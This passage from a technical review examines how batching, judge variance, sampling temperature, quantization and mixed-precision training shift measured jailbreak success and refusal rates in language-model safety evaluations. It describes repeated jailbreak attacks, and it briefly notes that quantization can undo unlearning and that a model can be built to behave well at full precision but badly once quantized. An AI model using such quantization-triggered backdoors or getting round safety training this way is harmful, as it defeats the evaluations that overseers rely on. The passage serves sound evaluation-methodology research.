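The second experiment extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 records, and the safety skew disappeared. Safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The safety flip rate depended heavily on the model. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict the rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a connection. How often batching changed a model's text at all was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation is inevitable, because a fixed scoring rule can't give a new label to unchanged text. But comparing texts requires no judge,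 so a laboratory can easily check whether a model's safety labels are likely to flip.

Of the safety flips in this experiment, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. If these counts are accurate, batching made these models slightly more cautious. However, the labels came from automated pattern matching, and most of the apparent flips in the first experiment turned out to be scoring errors. A similar review might not confirm the two-to-one split.

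### Other requests in the batch

On a busy server, the requests in a batch vary in content as well as number. In the third experiment, Kadadekar kept the batch size at 8 and changed which other requests the server was processing. The overall results did not detectably change. This is expected, since the sums used to compute a reply don't include other users' words.

The experiment could not settle the matter, though, because with 14,250 records it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more. A shift can never be larger than the churn, which was 2.39% for the most fragile model in the second experiment, so this experiment would have missed even a completely one-sided effect of that size. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the server had processed the requests together.

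Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards unsafe replies, the opposite direction from most flips in the second experiment. The two experiments used different sets of models and 31 flips is a small number, so there is no good evidence that batching generally pushes models in either direction.

### Removing the flips

Kadadekar's fourth experiment tested whether the kernels caused the flips. On an H100 GPU, it reran 55 cases that had flipped in the first experiment, using two versions of the kernels in vLLM, a widely used inference engine. With the standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed, but with batch-invariant kernels, none did. The result doesn't depend on the scorer's accuracy, because the texts themselves stopped changing.

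This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these 22 flips. It covers only three small models, on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU. Kadadekar also chose the 55 cases because they had already flipped, so 22 in 55 is not an estimate of how often flips occur. Even with the standard kernels, 33 of the cases did not flip again, and only 15 of the 22 that did flipped in the original direction. The prompts that flip in one set of runs may therefore be a poor guide to which will flip in another.

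### Changed text and changed labels

Batching changes the wording of replies much more often than it changes their labels. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, re-ran 700 attack prompts against Vicuna-7B, an older open chat model, using greedy decoding. The software grouped the prompts into different batches the second time, and 6.3% of the replies differed. The median pair matched for 448 characters before diverging into two coherent continuations. By that point, the model has usually refused or begun to comply, which helps explain why so few labels change.

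### Temperature and seeds

Larsen's experiment allows a direct comparison between the variation that remains at temperature zero and the variation that random sampling adds. The table gives the share of prompts that received more than one label across five seeds.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
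| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Sampling increased the share for every model, but by very different amounts. Llama was among the most stable models at temperature zero and the least stable at 1.0, so stability under greedy decoding doesn't predict stability under sampling. Despite the extra variation, the overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%), perhaps because some replies had become too incoherent to count as help.

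The figures at temperature zero are much higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%, but they aren't directly comparable because they cover five runs instead of two and include the judge's own errors. A fairer comparison uses Larsen's finding that, for Llama at temperature zero, a single reply matched the majority label of the five replies 98.7% of the time. Two replies can disagree only if at least one of them differs from the majority, so two single runs would disagree on at most 2.6% of prompts. This upper bound is close to the top of Kadadekar's range for 15 models. At temperature 1.0, a single reply matched the majority only 90.3% of the time.

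How often the label changes also depends on the type of request. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies, across all seeds and temperatures, had the same label. Of 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 requests about hacking and none of 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that replies vary more when it is unclear whether complying would do harm. A flip rate measured on one list of prompts may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

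### Repeating an attack

Many attacks search at random for a prompt that works, so a second run may find different prompts and succeed on different requests. To measure this, Alotaibi and Ahmed took an attack that searches over combinations of ready-made sentences and ran it three times, with different seeds, on the same 100 harmful requests and with no safeguards around the model. The average correlation (φ) between runs was 0.620, where 1 means two runs succeed on exactly the same requests and 0 means their successes are unrelated.

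This correlation is easier to interpret as churn. If two runs have the same success rate p, then

churn = 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ).

The attack succeeded in 74% of attempts, so a φ of 0.620 corresponds to a churn of about 15%. Roughly 15 of the 100 requests would succeed in one run and fail in the other, even though the overall success rate was the same.

Some of this churn came from the judge, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call the grader. They had it label the same saved replies in two separate sets of calls and took the majority verdict from each set. Between the two sets of verdicts, φ averaged 0.926 and 1% to 8% of labels flipped. Most of the disagreement between runs of the attack therefore came from the random search, with smaller contributions from the judge and from batching. Alotaibi and Ahmed changed the seeds on purpose, so this is not nondeterminism in the strict sense, but a second laboratory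 that repeats a published attack without the original seeds should expect this kind of variation.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) also repeated attacks with different seeds, using four attack methods and five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate varied by no more than 20 percentage points across five seeds, though the largest spread was 50 points. Each rate was measured on only ten prompts, so a 20-point difference is two prompts. These results are stronger evidence that ten prompts are too few than that changing the seed normally shifts a success rate by tens of points.

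### A hundred attempts that were really one

Batching noise can also hide a mistake in an experiment's design. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report such a mistake of their own in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They tested attacks that get 100 attempts at each request and need only one success. One attack always produced the same prompt for a given request, and they ran the model at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so all 100 attempts were the same and the replies differed only because of batching.

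The formula for success within K attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, assumes that the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one success. Repeating the same attempt 100 times leaves the chance at about 5%, plus whatever batching noise adds. Such an experiment would make an attack with a fixed prompt look weaker than it is, especially next to an attack that changes its prompt every time.

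The mistake was hard to see because every saved reply really came from the model and many of the replies differed. Zhang, Liu and their co-authors corrected it by raising the temperature to 1.0 for both attacks and rerunning everything. They recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio in their corrected experiments was between 0.97 and 1.00, whereas Thinking Machines' test at temperature zero produced 80 distinct replies in 1,000 runs, a ratio of 0.08. A low ratio isn't always a sign of an error, since a safety filter that blocks every attempt may return the same standard refusal each time.

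### The judge as a source of variation

A judge is usually a language model as well, and its version, number format, temperature and serving stack can all differ between laboratories. Its verdict is often only a word or a score, so rounding has fewer chances to change it than to change a long reply. But if the judge assigns nearly equal probability to "harmful" and "harmless", rounding can still reverse the label.

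Several judge models have graded identical inputs differently at temperature zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to their grader and found that the score differed in 17.6% of pairs and the label in 4.7%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which covers general judging tasks rather than safety, reports flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's flips were concentrated in 7 of 29 questions. Both models are hosted, so the likely cause is numerical variation on the provider's servers, but an outside experimenter can't confirm that.

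A judge that changes 4.7% of its labels would hide the 0.16% effect that Kadadekar found for batching. Kadadekar's pattern matching avoided this problem because it always gives the same text the same label, but it misread many refusals. Kadadekar describes the third experiment's scoring as pattern matching in one place and as done by a 7-billion-parameter judge in another. That judge used 8-bit weights, while the models under test used 16-bit weights. None of these experiments measured how a judge's numerical precision affects its verdicts.

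A judge's temperature can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Monteuuis and colleagues ran two versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on their own GPUs. At temperature zero, ten verdicts on the same reply were always identical. At an intermediate temperature they often differed, and counting an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were "harmful" reduced success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. At temperature 1.0, success rates under this ten-verdict rule were 15 to 54 points lower than at temperature zero, with the largest drop from 86% to 32%.

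The drop doesn't establish Monteuuis and colleagues' conclusion that a single verdict overstates how often attacks succeed. If a judge calls a truly harmful reply harmful 90% of the time, the chance of ten such verdicts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the stricter rule would wrongly reject most such replies. The experiment shows that the judge was inconsistent, but finding out whether it was too strict or too lenient would require comparing its verdicts with correct labels.

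Judges can also decline to give a verdict. Alotaibi and Ahmed's judge did so for 240 of 8,003 replies, mostly replies to successful attacks. A second judge, from a different developer, rated 167 of the 240 as harmful. Counting the missing verdicts as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. If an update makes a judge decline more often, a laboratory that counts missing verdicts this way could report a fall in attack success even though the model under test had not changed.

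Replacing the judge has an even larger effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models and scored the results in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% when they counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, 20.0% with a trained classifier, and 26.8% with a language model following written scoring instructions. For an attack that translates requests into less common languages, the three rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of this attack's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The three procedures also differed in how they selected among multiple replies to the same request, so the gaps don't come entirely from the judges.

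Taking a majority vote among repeated verdicts can make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected five verdicts on each reply. Without seeing the verdicts, one of the researchers labelled the 341 replies on which the five had split. The human labels matched the majority verdict only 56% of the time, which was no better than chance given how often each label occurred.

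A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that accuracy often fell to near chance when the attack, the model or the type of request changed. The human labels covered only replies that another automated judge had already called harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that judges usually get right. The result therefore applies to the harder replies, which are also the most likely to decide whether an attack appears to work.

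## What does storing a model at lower precision do to its refusals?

Many laboratories test a compressed copy of a model because the original does not fit on their hardware. They usually compress it by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 instead of 16. Copies with 8-bit weights usually refuse about as often as the original. Some 4-bit copies do too, but for others the rate of compliance with harmful requests rises or falls by at least ten percentage points, a much larger change than batching causes.

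### How quantization works

A quantizer divides the weights into small groups and rounds each group separately. Suppose a group contains the four weights −0.30, −0.07, 0.11 and 0.45. Four bits can distinguish 16 levels, so the quantizer spaces 16 levels evenly from the smallest weight to the largest. The distance between levels, called the scale, is

(0.45 − (−0.30)) / 15 = 0.05.

The quantizer then rounds each weight to the nearest level and stores only that level's number, from 0 to 15.

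| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Fourth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| **Stored number** | 0 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| **Value the model uses** | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| **Rounding error** | 0 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |

Real groups are larger. In the main format that Kaya tested, each group has 64 weights and takes another 32 bits for its scale and starting point, so the format uses 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 fit the weights more closely but use 5 bits per weight.

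Most 4-bit formats affect only storage, and the software converts the weights back to 16-bit numbers before multiplying. Quantization error enters once, when someone makes the compressed file, and is the same in every later run, whereas the rounding errors in a BF16 or FP16 calculation arise in each run and can change with the batch size or the GPU. Quantization error is also much larger. Converting a weight to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, while in Kaya's 4-bit copies the error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the matrix's overall size. A quantized copy is therefore a different model, and its results do not show what the original would do, though they may be perfectly repeatable.

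There are also many ways to quantize the same model. The simplest is to round every weight to the nearest level, as above. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model first. GPTQ uses the results to adjust the weights it hasn't yet rounded, compensating for errors in those it has. AWQ uses them to rescale the weights so that the most influential ones lose less precision. Q4_K_M, a common choice on laptops, is a format from the inference engine llama.cpp with its own way of choosing scales. Each resulting copy, or build, has different rounding errors.

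### Why laboratories test quantized models

People store models at lower precision mainly to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but only about 39 GB at 4.5 bits. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, write that hospitals often cannot send patient data to a cloud service and so need a model that runs on a single local GPU. A safety researcher with a small budget has the same problem. One laboratory may test the original model while another tests a 4-bit copy, and both may report their results under the same model name.

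The judge may be quantized too. Kaya ran the whole study on an Apple computer with 16 GB of memory and used a 4-bit copy of a 14-billion-parameter model as the main judge. At 16 bits, the judge's weights alone would have taken 28 GB.

Even an experimenter who downloads the original weights may be testing at reduced precision, because inference engines can quantize the key-value cache, which stores the model's record of earlier tokens. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested cache quantization on 11 models with 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed differed between model families, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Cache quantization is set when the model is served, so the model's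 file name doesn't show whether it was used.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya measured whether 4-bit copies of three chat models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, changed their refusals by more than a harmless disturbance would. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but kept the plan in a private repository, not a public registry. The 8-bit copies served as the harmless disturbance, or null, and flipped 3 to 10% of labels with no significant net shift in the refusal rate. Evidence of an effect at 4 bits therefore has to come from a shift in that rate, not from individual flips.

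The same pattern appears in tests for social bias. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) evaluated 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Responses that were uncertain before quantization were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

Kaya ran two tests. In the first, the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. This measures how easily a model abandons a refusal. In the second, the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of replies the judge counted as compliant between the original and the 4-bit copy.

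| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 points. The increase was 19.4 points based on human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the gap between these two estimates probably comes from replies cut off by the 128-token limit, in which the judge tended to miss harm. The increase was 11.0 points when judged by Llama Guard, a second judge model. All three estimates show an increase, so the direction is fairly secure, but the size remains uncertain.

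In the free-start test, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. Of the 67 labels that changed, 54 went from compliance to non-compliance, a split that would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The 8-bit copy's compliance rate was only 1.3 points lower than the original's. In the forced-start test, 104 of the 562 labels changed for the 4-bit copy, but 52 changed in each direction, so the overall compliance rate stayed the same.

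The 4-bit copy of Llama refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 9.5% for the original. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the copy had become more likely to refuse requests in that style, rather than better at recognising harm. The fall in compliance therefore doesn't mean that quantization made Llama safer.

An audit can easily overstate such an effect if it measures it on the prompts used to develop the test. On the 200 prompts that Kaya used to develop the free-start test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Llama's shift also shrank on new prompts, from 14.5 points to 10.3, but remained clear.

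### The size of the error and its pattern

These shifts have two possible explanations. A model's refusals might be so fragile that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push them the same way. Or the direction of the shift might depend on which weights happened to round up and which rounded down. To test these explanations, Kaya made versions of each model with errors as large as the real ones but arranged differently, and versions with the real errors halved or doubled. The second column of the table applies each change to the four-weight example, and the last two columns give the resulting shift in compliance in the test where that model had shifted.

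| Version | Errors in the four-weight example | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 0, +0.02, −0.01, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror | 0, −0.02, +0.01, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | for example −0.01, 0, 0, +0.02 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three versions) | random noise of the same overall size | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
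| Half the error | 0, +0.01, −0.005, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | 0, +0.04, −0.02, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the disturbance alone does not seem to explain Qwen2.5-3B's shift towards compliance, because its six random versions moved that way by an average of only 0.4 points. The average shift for Llama was −1.1 points, and both intervals include zero. The mirror versions, which reverse every error, moved in the opposite direction from the real copies. Neither mirror result differs clearly from zero on its own, but the gap between the mirror and the real copy is 9.2 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 14.0 points for Llama, both well outside the margin of error.

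The scaled versions point the same way. If *a* is the multiple of the real error that a version contains, with −1 for the mirror and 1 for the 4-bit copy, the shift is roughly

4.6 × *a* points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 × *a* points for Llama.

So the behaviour changes gradually as the weights move in the direction of the rounding errors. Kaya also added the actual rounding errors to the original weights and stored the result at 16 bits. This version reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points, which rules out the 4-bit kernels as the main cause.

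The controls show that the direction of each shift depends on the particular rounding error. They do not show that quantization is worse than other disturbances of the same size. One random version of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and another complied 7.3 points less often. The six random results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real copy's shift of −10.3 points is less than two standard deviations from their mean. It could be an unusually large draw from the same range, but six random versions are too few to tell. Llama's three shuffled versions also averaged nearly half the real shift, so some of the effect may not depend on the exact arrangement of errors.

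The usual specifications don't predict which copies will change. Q4_K_M and the format with groups of 32 both use 5 bits per weight, but in the forced-start test Q4_K_M moved Qwen2.5-3B by −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other format moved it by +4.1. Q4_K_M still flipped 15.8% of the labels, but flips in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

Likelihood, a common check on whether compression has damaged a model, did no better. Kaya measured the probability each copy assigned to the original's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the typical probability of a token by about 13% for Qwen2.5-3B and 4% for Llama, yet Llama had the larger shift in refusals. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, lowered Qwen2.5-3B's likelihood the most of any working build but left its forced-start rate almost unchanged. The most worrying case is the version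 of Llama with half the error. Its tokens were only about 0.5% less probable, a loss that few quality checks would detect, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

Kaya also measured the models' internal activity along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. The real errors shifted both models along this direction, as expected. But several builds whose behaviour had not changed also shifted along it, so the measurement would not have identified the affected copies.

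*Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on general text prediction and found that the methods tended to make their largest errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. Which texts have the largest errors seems to depend mostly on the model. In Kaya's data, by contrast, whether refusals rise or fall also depends on the build.

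The study covers three small models and one greedy reply per prompt. Only the forced-start test has human labels. The author assigned all of them, comparing the two replies side by side without knowing which build had written each. The free-start result relies on judge models. The main judge belongs to the same family as one of the tested models, and it undercounted harm wherever human labels were available to check it.

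### Why audits of quantized models disagree

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, reached a more alarming conclusion than Kaya's. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In seven of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ builds, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points, while a standard measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. The refusal rates of the six Q4_K_M builds, as scored by the judge model, changed by no more than 2.7 points.

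Both studies tested Llama-3.2-3B, and their results for it look contradictory:

| Study and build | Requests | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Kaya, rounding to nearest | Jailbreak prompts | Complied 10.3 points less |
| Kaya, GPTQ | Jailbreak prompts | Complied 5.2 points less |
| Kaya, AWQ | Jailbreak prompts | Complied 1.0 point more (not significant) |
| Kaya, Q4_K_M | Jailbreak prompts | Complied 2.5 points more (not significant) |
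| Kadadekar, GPTQ | Plain harmful requests | Refused 20.9 points less |
| Kadadekar, AWQ | Plain harmful requests | Refused 22.7 points less |

The type of request is probably not the whole explanation. Kaya also gave Llama plain harmful requests with nothing prefilled. The 4-bit copy complied slightly less often than the original (4.4% versus 6.4%), but the difference was not significant after correction.

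Differences between builds are a likelier cause. Two GPTQ files can differ in the sample text, group size and software used to make them, so their rounding errors can differ too. Twagirayezu and Mitra showed that the sample text alone can have a large effect. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.3% on a medical exam. A 4-bit GPTQ build scored 53.1% when the sample text came from Wikipedia, but only 26.9% when it came from medical exam questions. The exam tested accuracy, not refusal, but the result means that "4-bit GPTQ" does not identify a model precisely enough for another laboratory to reproduce a result.

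Something besides rounding may also have affected Kadadekar's largest figures. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B lost 68 points of refusal while its quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding errors do not normally improve a model's answers, so the build may have differed from its baseline in another way, such as how the software formatted the prompts. The 68-point fall is the largest listed for a GPTQ build, but by the judge model's labels no GPTQ build changed by more than 51 points. The affected builds also opened their refusals in more varied ways, which can mislead a scorer that looks for familiar phrases. Even so, 51 points is far too large a change to dismiss as a scoring problem, and a second judge model did not change the category of any of the ten builds that the audit had singled out.

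The safest method also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, applied three 4-bit methods to two models and measured the share of safe replies to 1,067 difficult questions:

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
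| QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, was the best choice for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so audits of the two models would have ranked the methods differently. AWQ lowered Llama's safety score by 3.6 points, but by only 0.6 on an easier set of questions. Judge error is unlikely to explain these results, because the judge agreed with human evaluators 92% of the time.

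Most audits use English prompts, which may hide part of the effect. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful requests in three languages. In English, a 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen-2.5-7B gave safe replies about as often as the original (87.0% compared with 87.1%), but its rate fell from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same method lowered the rate of safe replies by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic.

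Al Hakim and colleagues also propose a remedy: keeping the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits. With 60% of the weights protected, 66.1% of Llama's replies in Korean were safe, compared with 15.2% for the original model. That increase may suit someone deploying the model, but it would not help someone reproducing an experiment, because a faithful copy would have stayed near 15%.

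Storing a model at lower precision can make its replies incoherent, and safety tests can mistake those replies for compliance with harmful requests. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of harmful requests in BF16 and 77.6% with 4-bit weights. But the share of incoherent replies, which kept repeating the same short sequences of words, rose from 3% to 42%. Some of the replies that the judge counted as compliant may therefore have been incoherent. In a more extreme case, Al Hakim and colleagues found that one method that stores both weights and intermediate results in 8 bits made Gemma-7B produce only irrelevant or invalid text, which two of the benchmarks scored as a 100% attack success rate. They excluded that version of the model from their later analysis.

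Zhou, Cao and colleagues, in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, make a related distinction between failures where the model computes in the same way but with less accurate information and failures where the computation itself breaks down. They connect the second kind with the sudden loss of performance that usually occurs at 2 bits. Human evaluators in the study by Kharinaev and colleagues saw signs of both when they compared a 2-bit build of Llama with the original. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or repetitive replies rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

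Changing the judge can alter the measured compliance rate more than quantization does. Agnihotri and colleagues reported that, with a general-purpose language model as judge, the original Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of requests from one benchmark and the 4-bit copy fulfilled 19.0%. In a second experiment on the same benchmark, with a judge trained for the task, the rates were 35.9% and 44.1%. The two experiments also used different prompts, so the judge may not account for all of the gap. Compliance rose after quantization in both experiments, but comparing the original from the first with the 4-bit copy from the second would give an increase of 29 points.

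Relative percentages can also obscure the size of a change. Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five models on 450 harmful medical requests and reported that 4-bit quantization reduced refusals by 17.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.3% for Meditron-7B. But Meditron's drop was smaller in absolute terms. Its refusal rate fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, or about 13 requests, while Qwen's fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30. They labeled the responses with a keyword classifier, which they warn probably missed some of Meditron's refusals. Refusal rates varied much more between models than between precisions, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% before quantization.

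Other studies also report mixed results. According to Twagirayezu and Mitra, *Q-resafe* (2025) found that safety declined whether developers quantized a model after training or trained it with quantization in mind. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) varied precision and temperature together, and Kaya lists it among audits that found little change at 4 bits or found that some models refused more. Kaya also describes a study of 16 models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), which found that quantization narrows the margins between a model's options instead of adding random noise, and affects some kinds of decision more than others. A narrower margin doesn't change a decision by itself, but it means a smaller disturbance can change it.

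Results at 8 bits are more consistent. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction, Kadadekar's changed by at most 2.6 points on the judge's labels, and most of those tested by Al Hakim and colleagues stayed close to the original. An 8-bit copy is therefore usually a reasonable substitute for measuring a rate, but a poor one for studying a particular prompt, because individual labels flip. The failure of Gemma-7B shows that even the rate needs a check.

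### Quantization and unlearning

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as dangerous technical information or copyrighted text. It often makes small changes to many weights, which rounding can erase. Suppose unlearning moves the third weight in the earlier example from 0.11 to 0.09. Both values round to 0.10, so the change disappears from the quantized copy as long as the group's smallest and largest weights stay the same. If this happened throughout the model, quantizing the unlearned version would give nearly the same file as quantizing the original, with the unwanted knowledge intact. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cited in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), reports failures of this kind.

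The risk that lower precision restores unlearned knowledge should depend on how far unlearning moves the weights compared with the distance between quantization levels. It should be greatest at 4 bits or fewer, because an 8-bit format has 256 levels and preserves much smaller changes. A test of the 16-bit model therefore cannot show that the knowledge is missing from a 4-bit copy.

Rounding does not always weaken refusals, as it would if it simply erased safety training. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original. Someone can also deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized.

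## How do mixed-precision training and software versions change results?

Quantization rounds a model's weights after training, but rounding also happens throughout training. This affects safety experiments that train a model, for example to refuse harmful requests or to classify altered pictures correctly. Two laboratories can run the same training program on the same data and get different models, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, including any differences in rounding. A software update can also change training or test results even if the experimenter's code stays the same.

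### Mixed-precision training

Training repeats one cycle thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples, and the program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. In the backward pass, the program computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight changed. The optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust each weight slightly. The learning rate controls the size of these adjustments.

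Doing all of this in FP32 is slow and takes a lot of memory, but doing all of it in 16 bits loses information that training needs. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, introduced a compromise. One step works as follows:

1. The program rounds an FP32 master copy of the weights to 16 bits.
2. It runs the forward pass with the rounded weights, though long sums still use FP32.
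3. It multiplies the loss by a scaling factor, such as 1,024.
4. It runs the backward pass in 16 bits, which makes every gradient 1,024 times as large as it would otherwise have been.
5. It converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024.
6. It applies the updates to the FP32 master copy.

Mixed precision roughly halves the memory that training uses, and NVIDIA reports speedups of up to threefold for the models that do the most arithmetic.

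Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a factor to stop small gradients from becoming zero. The smallest positive number in FP16 is about 6.0 × 10⁻⁸, and anything less than half of that rounds to zero, including a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁸. With a scaling factor of 1,024, that gradient becomes 2.048 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 stores as about 2.050 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing by 1,024 in FP32 then gives 2.002 × 10⁻⁸, within about 0.1% of the true value.

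Only some models need loss scaling. Narang and colleagues' image classifiers didn't need it, but one of their object detectors could not learn in FP16 without it. With a scaling factor of only 8, the detector scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer became zero without loss scaling.

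A scaling factor can also be too large. If a scaled gradient exceeds FP16's maximum of about 65,500, it overflows to infinity, and the program normally skips that update. Most frameworks now lower the factor after an overflow and raise it again after a period without one. A rounding difference could cause an overflow on one machine but not on another, so one run would skip an update that the other applies.

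BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling. But its rounding steps are coarser than FP16's, which makes the FP32 master copy of the weights more important. Suppose a weight is exactly 1.0 and the optimizer adds 0.003. The next BF16 number after 1.0 is about 1.0078, and 1.003 is closer to 1.0, so the weight stays at 1.0. A hundred such updates, each rounded separately, would still leave it there. An FP32 master copy holds 1.003 after one update and 1.006 after two, which is past the midpoint between the two BF16 numbers (about 1.0039), so the 16-bit copy moves to 1.0078.

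Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser with and without a master copy. With the master copy, it matched FP32 training, but applying updates directly to FP16 weights made its accuracy 80% worse in relative terms. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, cites one study in which 77 to 98% of the weights of small language models never changed during fine-tuning in BF16, and another in which adding a master copy raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.143 to 0.187. It also cites a study that found BF16 alone adequate for further training on general text, so the damage depends on the task and probably on the learning rate.

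Researchers could easily misread this failure in a safety experiment. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model on examples of refusals and the refusal rate barely changes, the examples may be ineffective, or rounding may have erased most of the updates. A second laboratory that keeps a master copy might get a much larger effect from the same data.

Stochastic rounding is an alternative to keeping a master copy. The program chooses between the two neighbouring numbers at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, instead of always choosing the nearest. It would round 1.003 up to 1.0078 about 38% of the time and down to 1.0 otherwise. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that this brought BF16 weights close to the performance of FP32 weights. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (2025) reported better accuracy than ordinary mixed precision for models of up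 to 7 billion parameters. The method adds another source of randomness, so repeating a run exactly also requires reusing the seed for the rounding.

### Why training amplifies small differences

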